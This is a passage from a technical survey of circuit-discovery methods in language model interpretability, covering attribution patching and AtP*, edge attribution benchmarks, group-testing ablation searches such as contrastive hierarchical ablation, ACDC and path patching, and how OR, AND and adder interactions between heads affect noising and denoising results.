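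AtP* handles this with *GradDrop*, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute estimates. Suppose the head is in layer 9 of 12 and all the compensation comes from layer 10. Blocking layer 10 gives an estimate of −2.00, blocking the head's own layer gives zero, and the other ten passes each give −0.002. GradDrop divides by 11 instead of 12 because the pass that blocks the head's own layer always gives zero, so the score is (2.00 + 10 × 0.002)/11, or 0.18. The closeness to 0.20 is a coincidence, but the score is about 90 times the size of the original estimate, so the head now has a chance of reaching the shortlist.

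Kramár and colleagues looked at the three worst misses among neurons that GradDrop corrected in the open model Pythia-12B. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects largely cancel. The third had no direct effect, so its miss must have a different cause, perhaps two indirect routes that cancel.

### AtP* as a filter

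Kramár and colleagues use the estimates to decide the order of exact tests. They start with the largest and patch components one at a time, a step they call verification. In 2024 they compared this with several other ways of choosing the order, on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters:

- *Subset sampling* patches random subsets of components. It estimates a component's effect as the average change when the subset includes it minus the average change when it doesn't. If each subset includes a component with probability *p*, interactions between pairs bias the estimate by *p* times the sum of that component's interactions. They used values of 1% and 3% for *p*.
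- *Blocks* patches fixed groups, then tests the members individually, starting with the group that had the largest effect.
- *Hierarchical search* arranges the groups in levels and splits the strongest ones into smaller groups.

They also included exact patching in random order. They measured each method by the number of forward passes needed to find the *K* components with the largest true effects, counting both the estimates and the exact tests. If the five strongest components rank 1, 2, 3, 5 and 40 on the estimated list, a researcher has to run 40 exact tests to find them all, instead of the five a perfect list would need. One severe underestimate can therefore account for most of the exact tests, while each overestimate adds only one.

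Attribution patching beat every alternative on this measure. AtP* improved on it, although its extra backward passes added compute without any benefit where there were no additional misses to correct. Attribution patching also did only somewhat worse on a pair of unrelated text passages than on closely matched prompts. When Kramár and colleagues required finding only 90% of the top components, the remaining misses were a small minority.

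GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many prompts, because the cancellations tend to differ between prompts. Kramár and colleagues recommend full AtP* for a single pair of prompts, the softmax correction alone for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. They are less confident about whole layers, where a patch makes a bigger change and the linear approximation may be worse, but there are few enough layers to test exactly. They also found that AtP* did notably worse on indirect object identification with denoising than with noising, and could not satisfactorily explain why.

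### How large a missed effect could be

Verification exposes overestimates but gives no information about components the researcher never tests. Kramár and colleagues check these by setting aside the top components (1,024 in their examples) and patching random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, they compare the average change with and without it, as in subset sampling, and use a *t*-test to check whether its true effect could be as large as some value θ. They report the smallest θ that the data rule out for every remaining component at the chosen confidence level, such as 99%. They don't need to adjust for the number of components, because the bound holds only if every test passes.

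Testing small random subsets of components limits the size of a missed effect, but it doesn't give the number of components missed or the probability that the screen missed one. It also assumes that effects are approximately additive and that the changes are roughly normally distributed. Kramár and colleagues found that these assumptions tended to hold in the cases they checked. A component that matters only when several others fail could still be missed, since small random subsets will rarely include the right combination. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small are a mild case of this. Gradient scores don't account for such interactions either.

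The check adds relatively little compute to verification when the researcher wants an average over many pairs of prompts, because each random subset can use a different pair. It adds much more when the researcher is studying a single pair.

### Gradient methods since 2024

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits of many sizes. One of their measures is the area between a circuit's faithfulness and the ideal value of 1 as the circuit grows from none of the model's edges to all of them, so lower is better. These are the results for indirect object identification:

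| Method | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching did much worse than the estimates on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because exact patching was so slow that they had to use fewer prompts. If so, an approximation averaged over many prompts can be more useful than an exact measurement on a few. They also note that exact patching tests each edge separately, so its scores may not predict what happens when many edges change at once.

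A second measure is higher for circuits that perform the task better. On Qwen, EAP scored 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 for random edges, while EAP-IG with blended inputs scored 1.63. On GPT-2 Small, EAP scored 1.20, EAP-IG 1.85 and exact patching 2.30. EAP-IG with blended inputs was the best method on average, but plain EAP did better on multiple-choice questions about colours in Llama 3.1 8B, with an area of 0.09 against 0.14 for EAP-IG.

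These areas are not very informative about small shortlists, because circuits with less than 5% of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. *EAP-GP* (2025) compares methods at those sizes. To reduce the saturation problem, it introduces a variant that, according to *CircuitKIT* (2026), keeps the same product of difference and slope but replaces the straight line between the two inputs with another path. On naming the country for a given capital, circuits with 0.8% of the edges scored 44% with EAP, 75% with EAP-IG and 83% with EAP-GP. On indirect object identification, EAP-GP and EAP-IG were never more than 3 percentage points apart, and EAP-IG was ahead at two of the seven sizes. Mueller and colleagues' comparison doesn't include EAP-GP or AtP*, so it doesn't show how either compares with the other methods.

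*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked well in a competition based on the same benchmark. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that all the EAP variants need a corrupted version of each prompt that lines up with the original. This is easy to arrange with two names in a template, but much harder with ordinary text.

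### Choosing a shortlist and stopping early

The budget limits how many sites can be shortlisted for exact tests. The earlier search over 720 combinations of head and position had a budget of 50,000 forward passes. Screening on 200 pairs of prompts uses 800 passes, and each exact test on the same number of prompts uses 200, so the remaining budget covers 246 exact tests, about a third of the sites. The same number of tests would cover only 0.7% of the MLP neurons, so the quality of the ranking matters far more there. Screening is unnecessary for the 144 whole heads, since the budget covers an exact test of each.

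A researcher can also estimate a minimum length for the shortlist. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) ranks edges with EAP-IG and uses binary search to find the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. The search covers circuits from one edge up to 5% of the edges, which is about 1,600 possible sizes in GPT-2 Small, so it takes about 11 evaluations. It assumes that performance rises with circuit size, but adding negative heads can lower performance. The size it finds is best treated as a lower limit, because a faithful circuit can still be incomplete. The shortlist should be longer if exact tests near its end still find large effects.

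Testing sites in order of estimated effect lets a researcher stop early. Suppose the researcher wants the five strongest sites, the fifth-largest effect measured so far is 0.30, and no measured effect has been more than three times its estimate. If that ratio holds for the remaining sites, none with an estimate below 0.10 can enter the top five. But the ratio comes from sites with large estimates and may not hold for small ones. The saturated key in the example had a true effect more than 250 times its estimate and would be near the bottom of the list.

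The subset check gives a safer stopping rule. The researcher applies it to every untested site and stops if the resulting upper bound is below the fifth-largest measured effect. They should fix the number of subsets beforehand, because repeating the check until it passes lowers the actual confidence below the stated level.

If the screen drops an important component, searching the shortlist cannot recover it. Syed and colleagues, for example, got better circuits by running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept than by using EAP alone, but ACDC only removes edges, so it could not restore any that EAP had wrongly dropped. Running some exact tests on randomly chosen rejected sites can help detect such mistakes. With 246 tests, a researcher could use 196 on the shortlist and 50 on a random sample of the other 524 sites. If none of the 50 has an important effect, the 95% upper confidence bound is still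 about 30 important sites among the 524. A sample of this size would probably reveal a screen that drops many important sites, but it could easily miss a handful.

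## Testing groups and splitting them

Group tests can cover more components than individual tests, without relying on gradient estimates. In *binary group search*, a researcher ablates a whole group and discards it if its effect is clearly too small to matter. Otherwise, they split it in half and test each half the same way, until only single components are left. The search can miss a strong component if ablating hundreds of others along with it hides its effect.

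### Four strong components among 1,024

In the earlier example, 4 of 1,024 components are strong, and we again assume that the tests are noiseless and that effects within a group don't cancel. The first test covers all 1,024 components and finds an effect, so the researcher tests both halves. In the worst case, each half contains two strong components and the next split separates them, so after two tests on groups of 512 and four on groups of 256, each group of 256 has one strong component. At every level from then on, the researcher splits the four groups that show an effect and tests the eight halves, down to single components. That adds eight levels of eight tests, for a total of 1 + 2 + 4 + 64 = 71. If all four strong components fall in the same group of four, the search needs only 23 tests.

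Other procedures need different numbers of tests in the same situation:

| Procedure | Most tests needed |
|---|---:|
| One component at a time | 1,024 |
| 64 groups of 16, then every member of the groups that respond | 128 |
| Binary tree, testing both halves | 71 |
| Repeated binary splitting | 45 |
| Generalised binary splitting | 39 |
| Counting bound | 36 |

The two-stage scheme with groups of 16 is Dorfman's original method. Kramár and colleagues note that when the group size is fixed, a large group takes more tests to search once it responds, but small groups take more tests to cover everything. Splitting groups repeatedly avoids the need to choose one size.

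Some of the tree's 71 tests are redundant. If a group responds and its first half doesn't, the second half must contain a strong component, so it needn't be tested. Repeated binary splitting uses this shortcut to find one strong component at a time, setting each aside before searching the rest. According to *Adaptive Group Testing on Networks with Community Structure* (2021), finding *d* strong components among *n* this way takes at most *d*⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + *d* + 1 tests, even when *d* is unknown. The method's weakness, as *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* points out, is that it keeps testing large groups that are almost certain to respond. Generalised binary splitting starts with smaller groups, but choosing their size requires a good estimate of *d*.

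The full tree still has practical advantages for neural networks. All the tests at one level can run in parallel, so the search takes 11 rounds, whereas repeated splitting may take 45 tests in sequence. The full tree also tolerates noise better because it tests both halves, so one false negative doesn't send the search into the wrong half as it does with the shortcut.

The tree saves little on GPT-2 Small's 144 heads. With ten strong heads it needs up to 111 tests, and with 26 it can need 199, more than the 144 needed to test every head individually. Aldridge and colleagues cite a proof that no adaptive procedure can guarantee an improvement over individual tests when at least 36.9% of the items are positive. Binary group search is more useful for neurons, which are far more numerous.

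### Contrastive hierarchical ablation

In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) apply binary group search to tens of thousands of neurons. Their pipeline, MechaRule, finds neurons that matter for a behaviour, then looks for a readable rule that predicts when each one matters. They call the search step *contrastive hierarchical ablation* (CHA). One test task is arithmetic, with prompts such as "137 + 48 =" and numbers up to 299.

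A "neuron" in this work is one of the numbers that an MLP adds to the residual stream, not one of the units inside the MLP. CHA searches each layer separately, and its candidates are the neurons that EAP-IG, the gradient method, has shortlisted. In the language model Qwen2-1.5B, the shortlist includes every neuron, 43,008 in total (1,536 in each of 28 layers).

Before the search, Sovrano and colleagues separate the prompts that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The first set is for finding neurons whose ablation breaks correct answers, and the second is for finding neurons whose ablation repairs wrong ones. They then divide each set into two *slices*, one with the prompts that match a rule and one with the prompts that don't. The rule is learned from the model's successes and failures, and might be that the first number is divisible by 3 or that the result lies between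 175 and 200.

To ablate a group, they replace each neuron's activation with its mean over 256 prompts, calculated separately for each position in the answer. They do this only while the model generates its answer, so its processing of the prompt stays intact. An answer *flips* if it changes from correct to incorrect or the reverse, and the *flip rate* is the share of answers in a slice that flip. The strength of a group *A* is the larger of its flip rates in the two slices:

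$$E(A) = \max\{\delta_+(A), \delta_-(A)\}$$

Taking the larger rate avoids underrating neurons that the model uses for only some sums. If a neuron breaks 30% of the matching answers and none of the others, its strength is 0.3, whereas its average over two equal slices would be only 0.15. Sovrano and colleagues count a neuron as strong if its strength is at least 0.2, a threshold they chose to exceed small random fluctuations.

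For each layer, CHA then works as follows:

1. Start with all the layer's candidates as one group.
2. Ablate the group on up to 64 prompts from each slice and count the flips.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the flip rate in each slice and take the larger bound.
4. If that bound is below 0.2, discard the group.
5. If the bound is 0.2 or more and the group contains only one neuron, keep that neuron.
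6. Otherwise split the group in two and repeat from step 2 for both parts.

The first split separates neurons with positive EAP-IG scores from those with negative ones, which may reduce cancellation within groups. Later splits divide a group into equal halves.

Step 3 uses the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, a cautious estimate of how high the true flip rate could be. For each slice, the bound is the flip rate at which there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing as few flips as were observed, or fewer. With 64 prompts, the bound is 0.056 for no flips, 0.193 for six and 0.21 for seven. Since the threshold is 0.2, the search discards a group only if at most six of the 64 answers flip in each slice. If the prompts are random draws, the search keeps a group with a true flip rate of 10% in both slices about 71% of the time, even though that rate is only half the threshold.

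CHA also judges single neurons by their upper bounds, so the final list can include some that fall short of 0.2. In Qwen2-7B, CHA kept one neuron that broke 2% of the correct answers in one slice and 11% in the other, because its upper bound was 0.21. A researcher who needs to exclude such neurons should retest the list on new prompts. The bound is also approximate, because the Clopper–Pearson formula assumes random draws, whereas Sovrano and colleagues chose prompts that were spread out across the model's internal representations.

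Raising the threshold makes the search smaller. On Qwen2-1.5B, a threshold of 0.5 reduced the average number of group ablations from 824 to 225, but the number of neurons for which MechaRule could extract a rule also fell, from 37 to 15.

### Masking and saturation inside a group

CHA can find a strong neuron only if every group containing it, from the whole layer downwards, also has a strength of at least 0.2. Sovrano and colleagues call the pattern that makes this possible *overtopping*: a few neurons have effects so large that they remain visible in a big group and account for most of what it does. A group from layer 4 of Qwen2-7B shows the pattern clearly. These are the shares of correct answers that ablation broke:

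| Ablated neurons | Slice matching the rule | Other slice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Group of 475 | 99% | 100% |
| First part, 237 neurons | 16% | 19% |
| Second part, 238 neurons | 100% | 99% |
| One neuron from the second part | 97% | 100% |
| One neuron from the first part | 7% | 15% |

A single neuron breaks nearly every answer, so the result for the whole group doesn't reveal the weaker neurons in the first part. This *masking* doesn't harm the search, because the group still responds and CHA splits it, then tests the first part without the dominant neuron. Masking would do more harm in a regression on group results, because the result for any group that includes the dominant neuron carries almost no information about the others.

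*Saturation* has a similar effect when several neurons break the same answers. In layer 26, one neuron broke 57% of the answers in the slice that didn't match the rule and another broke 46%, but a group of 860 containing both broke only 61%. If the group breaks every answer that either neuron breaks alone, the two must overlap on at least 42% of the prompts. A yes/no measure makes saturation worse, since an answer already wrong can't become more wrong. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) reports the same problem with attention heads, where accuracy loses information at its floor or near its ceiling.

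Sovrano and colleagues prove that CHA tests every strong neuron individually, with high probability, if groups containing a strong neuron always reach the threshold and the confidence bounds hold. Every group on the path from the whole layer down to a strong neuron then has a true strength of at least 0.2, so its upper bound is also at least 0.2 and CHA never discards it. Keeping the number of tests low also requires groups without a strong neuron to fall below the threshold. If many weak neurons together flip more than 20% of the answers, CHA doesn't lose any strong neurons, but it wastes tests on splitting groups that contain no strong neurons.

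The proof also requires the error probabilities of all tested groups to add up to no more than a fixed limit. Sovrano and colleagues instead gave each group its own 5% error level, because the stricter version discarded too few groups to be useful. The tree for one layer of Qwen2-1.5B can contain 3,071 groups. If they shared a 5% limit equally, the search could discard a group only when none of its 64 answers flipped in either slice. Without a shared limit, the reported searches have no overall guarantee, and the best evidence for them is a direct comparison with brute force.

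### Comparison with testing every neuron

For the comparison, Sovrano and colleagues ablated every shortlisted neuron individually, but because of the compute required, they did so for only one rule-based split per combination of task, model and direction. This exhaustive search found 1,198 strong neurons. CHA recovered 791 of them (66.0%) using 2.14% as many ablations. Among neurons that flipped at least half the answers in a slice, it recovered 129 of 133 (97.0%). These totals include a second task about harmful requests, but 803 of the 1,198 neurons come from arithmetic.

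CHA did best on Qwen2-1.5B's correct answers, where it recovered all 38 strong neurons with about 1,130 ablations instead of 43,008 (2.63%). A noiseless tree search would need at most about 860 ablations to find 38 neurons spread over 28 layers, so cautious pruning added relatively few here.

The results for arithmetic vary greatly with the direction of the flip. Adding up the figures for the three models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B and GPT-J-6B, gives:

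| Strength when ablated alone | Breaking correct answers | Repairing wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 233 of 364 (64%) | 10 of 141 (7%) |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 134 of 143 (94%) | 6 of 54 (11%) |
| 0.5 or more | 89 of 89 (100%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| All strong neurons | 456 of 596 (77%) | 24 of 207 (12%) |

The gap appears at every level of strength, so weaker repairs don't fully explain it. The four strongest neurons that CHA missed across both tasks all repaired arithmetic. The overall figure of 97.0% is therefore high in large part because there are few strong repair neurons.

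CHA's results look even better when Sovrano and colleagues count how many answers the neurons it found can flip. For every correct arithmetic answer in all three models, ablating at least one of these neurons by itself makes the answer wrong. In Qwen2-7B, 72.8% of the wrong answers can each be corrected by ablating one of these neurons. But an answer counts as corrected if any single neuron works, so each wrong answer gets 135 chances, one for each neuron that CHA found. Ablating all 135 together is a different intervention and might correct far fewer answers.

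To use the repairs, a researcher would have to know which neuron to ablate for which prompt. MechaRule's rules for individual neurons are a step towards this. For 114 of the 135 neurons, the rules predicted flips on held-out prompts with a correlation of at least 0.70, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The quality of the initial split also affects how many neurons MechaRule can extract rules for. Across both tasks, it could extract rules for 1,486 neurons when it formed the slices with real rules, but for only 242 when it learned those slicing rules from shuffled labels. Clustering the prompts by their internal representations instead of using rules gave 1,211.

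### Why repairs disappear inside groups

Sovrano and colleagues attribute the gap to the overtopping condition. This condition tends to hold when ablation suppresses a behaviour the model has learned, but much less often in the opposite direction, where a neuron can have a clear effect alone and almost none as part of a group.

One possible reason is that a sum has many wrong answers but only one right answer. Ablating more neurons usually breaks more answers, so testing a large group can still detect a neuron that breaks answers. But ablating a group can repair an answer only if the rest of the calculation still works. Suppose ablating one neuron would repair 30% of the wrong answers, but its layer also contains a neuron like the dominant one in layer 4. CHA first ablates the whole layer, including both neurons. The model can then probably no longer do the sum at all, so the answers stay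 wrong and CHA discards the layer.

The number of tests fits this account. In Qwen2-1.5B, the search for repairs used 0.42% as many ablations as brute force, or about 180 for 28 layers. Narrowing a layer of 1,536 neurons down to one takes more than 20 tests, so the search must have abandoned most layers while the groups were still large. It found 3 of the 23 strong repair neurons. Layer 12 of Qwen2-7B was an exception. Ablating a group of 237 neurons there repaired 35% of the wrong answers in one slice, and ablating just one of those neurons repaired 29%. The search also did better in GPT-J-6B, which solves only 2% of the problems, than in the other models, finding 10 of 16 repair neurons.

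Repairs violate a property that Aldridge and colleagues, in their work on group testing, call "only defects matter", meaning that a test's result depends only on how many positive items the group contains. Most of their standard noise models have this property. In one of them, positive items can go undetected through dilution, but adding more positives always makes detection more likely, and adding negatives makes no difference. With repairs, each neuron added to the group may do damage that hides the effect.

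Starting with smaller groups might help, but it takes more tests. *Improved Bounds and Algorithms for Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (2020) shows that if each group can contain at most ρ items, a search needs nearly *n*/ρ tests, because almost every item has to appear in at least one test. For 1,024 components in groups of at most 16, the tree search takes up to 96 tests instead of 71. For Qwen2-1.5B, covering all 43,008 neurons in groups of 16 takes 2,688 ablations, about 15 times as many as the whole search for repairs used. That is still only 6% of the ablations brute force would take, so it may be worth trying when the main goal is to find repairs.

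Researchers have used smaller groups of attention heads for similar reasons. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) ablates 32 heads at a time in its main pass, using 256 random groups. A second pass uses 1,024 groups of 8 to reduce the confusion caused by broad damage. The study also tests all 31 non-empty subsets of the five heads selected for each task, which directly reveals any masking among them. Testing every subset is practical only for a few heads, since ten heads would have 1,023 subsets.

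### Early layers and the shortlist

Exact ablation and EAP-IG find the most important neurons in different layers. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, 37 of the 50 neurons with the highest EAP-IG scores are in layer 27, near the output, and none are in layers 3 and 4. Of the 50 neurons with the largest effects in CHA's exact tests, 42 are in layers 3 and 4 and only four are in layers 26 and 27. Sovrano and colleagues suggest that EAP-IG favours neurons close to the output logits, while exact ablation identifies neurons that the model needs.

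A neuron can be indispensable for arithmetic without being specific to it. Ablating the dominant neuron in layer 4 broke almost every answer in both slices, which could mean that the ablation disrupts the model's output in general. Most of the neurons CHA found do seem task-specific, since only 9 of the 135 arithmetic neurons in Qwen2-7B were also among the 120 it found for harmful requests. The number of neurons found also depends on the replacement value. Sovrano and colleagues found 135 neurons with rules in Qwen2-7B when they replaced activations with the mean for each position, but 50 when they used real values close to the mean.

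A short EAP-IG shortlist would have excluded most of the early neurons before CHA could test them. The comparison with brute force can't reveal such losses, because both methods search the same shortlist. Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge this limit, so they kept their shortlists long. Cutting the EAP-IG list for Qwen2-1.5B to 25,000 entries reduced the number of neurons with rules from 37 to 24.

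These results seem to conflict with those of Kramár and colleagues, whose gradient screening beat both group-splitting methods they tried. But those methods used groups to rank components, assuming that effects roughly add up, and effects were measured as the change in log probability after patching. CHA uses a threshold on flips and doesn't need effects to add up. Sovrano and colleagues compared CHA with brute force, not with exact tests in EAP-IG order, so the early-layer result is only indirect evidence that CHA would do better on their task.

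When gradient scores and exact tests disagree this much, a long shortlist is safer, and with a tree search it adds few tests. Doubling the number of candidates adds one level to the tree, or about two tests for each strong neuron, as long as groups containing a strong neuron score above the threshold and the other groups score below it.

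## Greedy search when components interact

Binary group search returns a list of strong neurons. A researcher who wants a circuit also has to find out which components work together, usually through *greedy search*, which means making one change at a time, keeping it if the result is acceptable, and never reconsidering it. Earlier decisions alter the network used in later tests, so the outcome can depend on the order of the tests, especially when components can replace one another.

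### Deleting connections one at a time

The best-known greedy search is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. It starts with the whole network and deletes edges:

1. Run the corrupted prompts and save every activation.
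2. Start at the output and pick one of the edges leading into it.
3. Replace what this edge carries with its corrupted value. Every edge deleted earlier stays corrupted too.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the intact model's next-token probabilities and the altered network's. If it has risen by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing all the edges into a component, move back to the component before it, and continue until the input.

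With *G* for the full network and *H* for what remains of it, ACDC deletes edge *e* if

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

The threshold limits the damage from each deletion but not the total damage. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, a threshold of 0.095 left 34 of 1,377 edges, and the final KL divergence was 1.2, more than 12 times the threshold. The mean logit difference was 0.48 for the model and −1.7 for the circuit, so on average the circuit gave a wrong variable name a higher logit than the correct one. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 kept 258 edges and reduced the KL divergence to 0.33. A researcher therefore has to check the finished circuit's faithfulness separately.

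ACDC is adaptive because earlier results change the state of the network during later tests, but they save few tests because the list of edges to test stays the same. The algorithm as Conmy and colleagues describe it tests every edge once. With GPT-2 Small's 32,491 edges and 50 prompts, that takes 1.6 million forward passes, whereas edge attribution patching scores the same edges with the equivalent of about 200. An implementation of ACDC can skip the inputs of a component that has lost all its outgoing edges, which helps most when the final circuit is small. One run on indirect object identification took 8 minutes on an A100 GPU, but it treated each head's query, key and value inputs as one, which reduces the number of edges to about 11,600. Larger runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

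The 8-minute run found nine heads, all in Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26. With a threshold about 14 times lower, ACDC also found the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10, and heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues then varied the threshold and measured how well ACDC separated the edges of the hand-found circuit from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence but only 0.589 with logit difference. Deleting a negative head raises the logit difference, so a search designed to keep the logit difference high discards these heads at any threshold.

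Trying to match the model's logit difference makes the search less stable. Whether the search keeps an edge then depends on if the circuit's logit difference is above or below the model's at that moment, and in one early run the circuit's value ranged from 1.5 to 5.0. Even with KL divergence, the order in which edges are tested can matter. ACDC normally tests inputs from later layers first and, within a layer, goes from the highest-numbered head to the lowest. In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, Conmy and colleagues got better circuits by going from lowest to highest, although the numbering of heads is arbitrary.

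### Testing fewer connections, or retesting them all

*Path patching* measures how much one head, the sender, influences a later component, the receiver. The researcher corrupts the sender's output only along the route to the receiver and records the change in the logit difference. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) automates the backwards search that Wang and colleagues did by hand. The search starts with the logits as the receiver and every head as a possible sender. Heads with a large enough effect become the receivers in the next round, and the heads in earlier layers are the possible senders.

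A sender passes if the size of its effect exceeds the size of the mean effect by *K* standard deviations. Andersen and colleagues tried values of *K* from 1 to 2.5 and made the rule stricter for early layers. They also required at least one effect above a fixed minimum, because otherwise a receiver that no sender affects much would still be assigned a few senders by chance.

Earlier results do save tests here, because only heads that pass the cut-off become receivers. The search found a circuit of 21 heads for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Finding it takes at most 144 + 21 × 132 = 2,916 tests for one choice of settings, a quarter of the number of edges in ACDC's 8-minute run. But the search will miss a head that acts only through another head that fell below the cut-off.

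Accelerated path patching (APP) reduces the work further by pruning heads first. One pruning score combines the size of a head's weights with statistics of its activations. Another uses the difference between clean and corrupted activations, which favours heads that respond to the detail being changed. APP keeps the heads that either score selects, on average 44% of the total, and runs path patching on those. This reduced the computation by a factor of between 2.5 and 15. These are the results for indirect object identification, with performance as a percentage of the full model's logit difference:

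| Model | Path patching: heads | Performance | APP: heads | Performance | Path-patching heads that APP found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2 Small | 21 | 97% | 19 | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-2 Large | 193 | 93% | 92 | 68% | 48% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 62 | 76% | 36 | 76% | 56% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 121 | 61% | 137 | 62% | 74% |

In GPT-2 Large, pruning discarded 47% of the path-patching heads before any causal test, so most of the loss comes from pruning. APP did better on the smaller Qwen model, where it matched the original circuit's performance with 26 fewer heads. Across five tasks and four models, APP's circuits averaged 70% of the model's performance, compared with roughly 75% for path patching alone.

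*Greedy backward elimination* retests all the remaining components before every deletion and removes the one that matters least. Reducing GPT-2 Small's 144 heads to 26 this way takes 144 + 143 + … + 27 = 10,089 tests, or about two million forward passes at 200 prompts per test, whereas a single sweep of greedy deletion takes 144 tests. Retesting can be worthwhile, as Bair and colleagues' repeated sweeps showed, and it removes the dependence on an arbitrary order. But if two heads can replace each other, backward elimination still deletes one of them.

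### When either head is enough, and when both are needed

Suppose heads A and B control a behaviour that scores 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways such components can combine. In an OR gate, the score is 1 if either head has its clean value. In an AND gate, the score is 1 only if both heads have their clean values. In an ADDER gate, each head with its clean value adds separately to the score, say 0.5.

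| | OR | AND | ADDER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Corrupt one head in the clean run | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Corrupt both | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Restore one head in the corrupted run | 0 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 |
| Restore both | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Heads that greedy deletion keeps | last one tested | both | both |
| Heads that greedy restoration keeps | both | last one tested | both |

With the OR gate, corrupting either head alone changes nothing, so a sweep of single heads gives both an effect of zero. If greedy deletion tests A first, it finds no change and deletes A. Corrupting B then removes the whole behaviour, so B stays. Testing B first would leave A in the circuit instead. With the AND gate, corrupting either head removes the whole behaviour, so each has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, although corrupting both heads together has an effect of only 1.

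Restoring heads reverses the results for the two gates. The researcher starts from the corrupted run and restores one head at a time. If the output barely changes, the head stays restored and drops out of the search. If the output changes, the researcher corrupts the head again and counts it as part of the circuit. In the OR gate, restoring either head brings back the whole behaviour, so both count. In the AND gate, restoring A does nothing, so A stays restored and drops out. Restoring B then brings back the behaviour, so only B counts.

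Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a one-layer transformer with two heads feeding an OR gate. ACDC found only one head. A gradient-based pruning method found neither, because the gate's output has zero gradient when both heads are on. Chen and colleagues conclude more generally that, under noising, greedy search finds part of each OR gate, while linear estimates based on gradients find none of it. Screening with gradients can therefore remove both heads before a greedy search begins.

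The gates are also why faithfulness alone can't define a complete circuit. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour contains all the inputs of each AND and ADDER gate, but only one input of each OR gate. Searching instead for the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour also gives an incomplete result, with every input of each OR gate but only one input of each AND gate.

Chen and colleagues address this by searching in both directions and comparing the resulting circuits. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. The two searches need comparable thresholds, because a stricter search drops some ADDER edges, which then look like AND or OR edges. Chen and colleagues add a score that measures this misalignment. In a greedy search, the last-tested input of an OR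 gate also survives noising, so a plain comparison of the two circuits would classify it as an ADDER edge.

Research on language models has found that OR gates typically join backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often join routes that carry out different necessary functions.

### Hidden interaction terms

Real heads seldom form clean gates, but the gap between noising and denoising still measures how much a head depends on the rest of the network. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive this from causal mediation analysis, the statistical study of how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. Let *a* be the clean prompt, *a*′ the corrupted prompt and *M* a head. *Y*(*a*, *M*(*a*′)) is the output on the clean prompt when the head has its corrupted value. Then

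$$\underbrace{Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))}_{\text{noising effect}} = \underbrace{Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')}_{\text{denoising effect}} + \text{INT}$$

INT is the interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it, including the residual stream and the other heads in its layer. INT is −1 for a head in the OR gate above, +1 in the AND gate and 0 in the ADDER gate. The effect measured in any noising experiment includes INT.

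Vaidvanathan and colleagues also show what controls its size:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2\Psi\rVert$$

Here δ<sub>*M*</sub> is how far changing the prompt moves the head's output, δ<sub>*B*</sub> is how far it moves the bypass, and the last factor is the greatest curvature of the later computation Ψ between the values involved. If the later layers respond linearly, there is no interaction, however different the prompts are.

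Every head in GPT-2 Small was measured on 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Name mover 9.9 had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, 2.575. But its interaction term was −2.281, so its noising effect was only 0.294, the twelfth largest. The heads that detect the repeated name had denoising effects close to zero, because restoring one of them does little in a prompt with no repeated name. Nearly all their noising effect was interaction. Ranking heads by noising therefore undervalues some of the heads that copy the answer, while ranking by denoising misses most of the heads that determine which name to copy.

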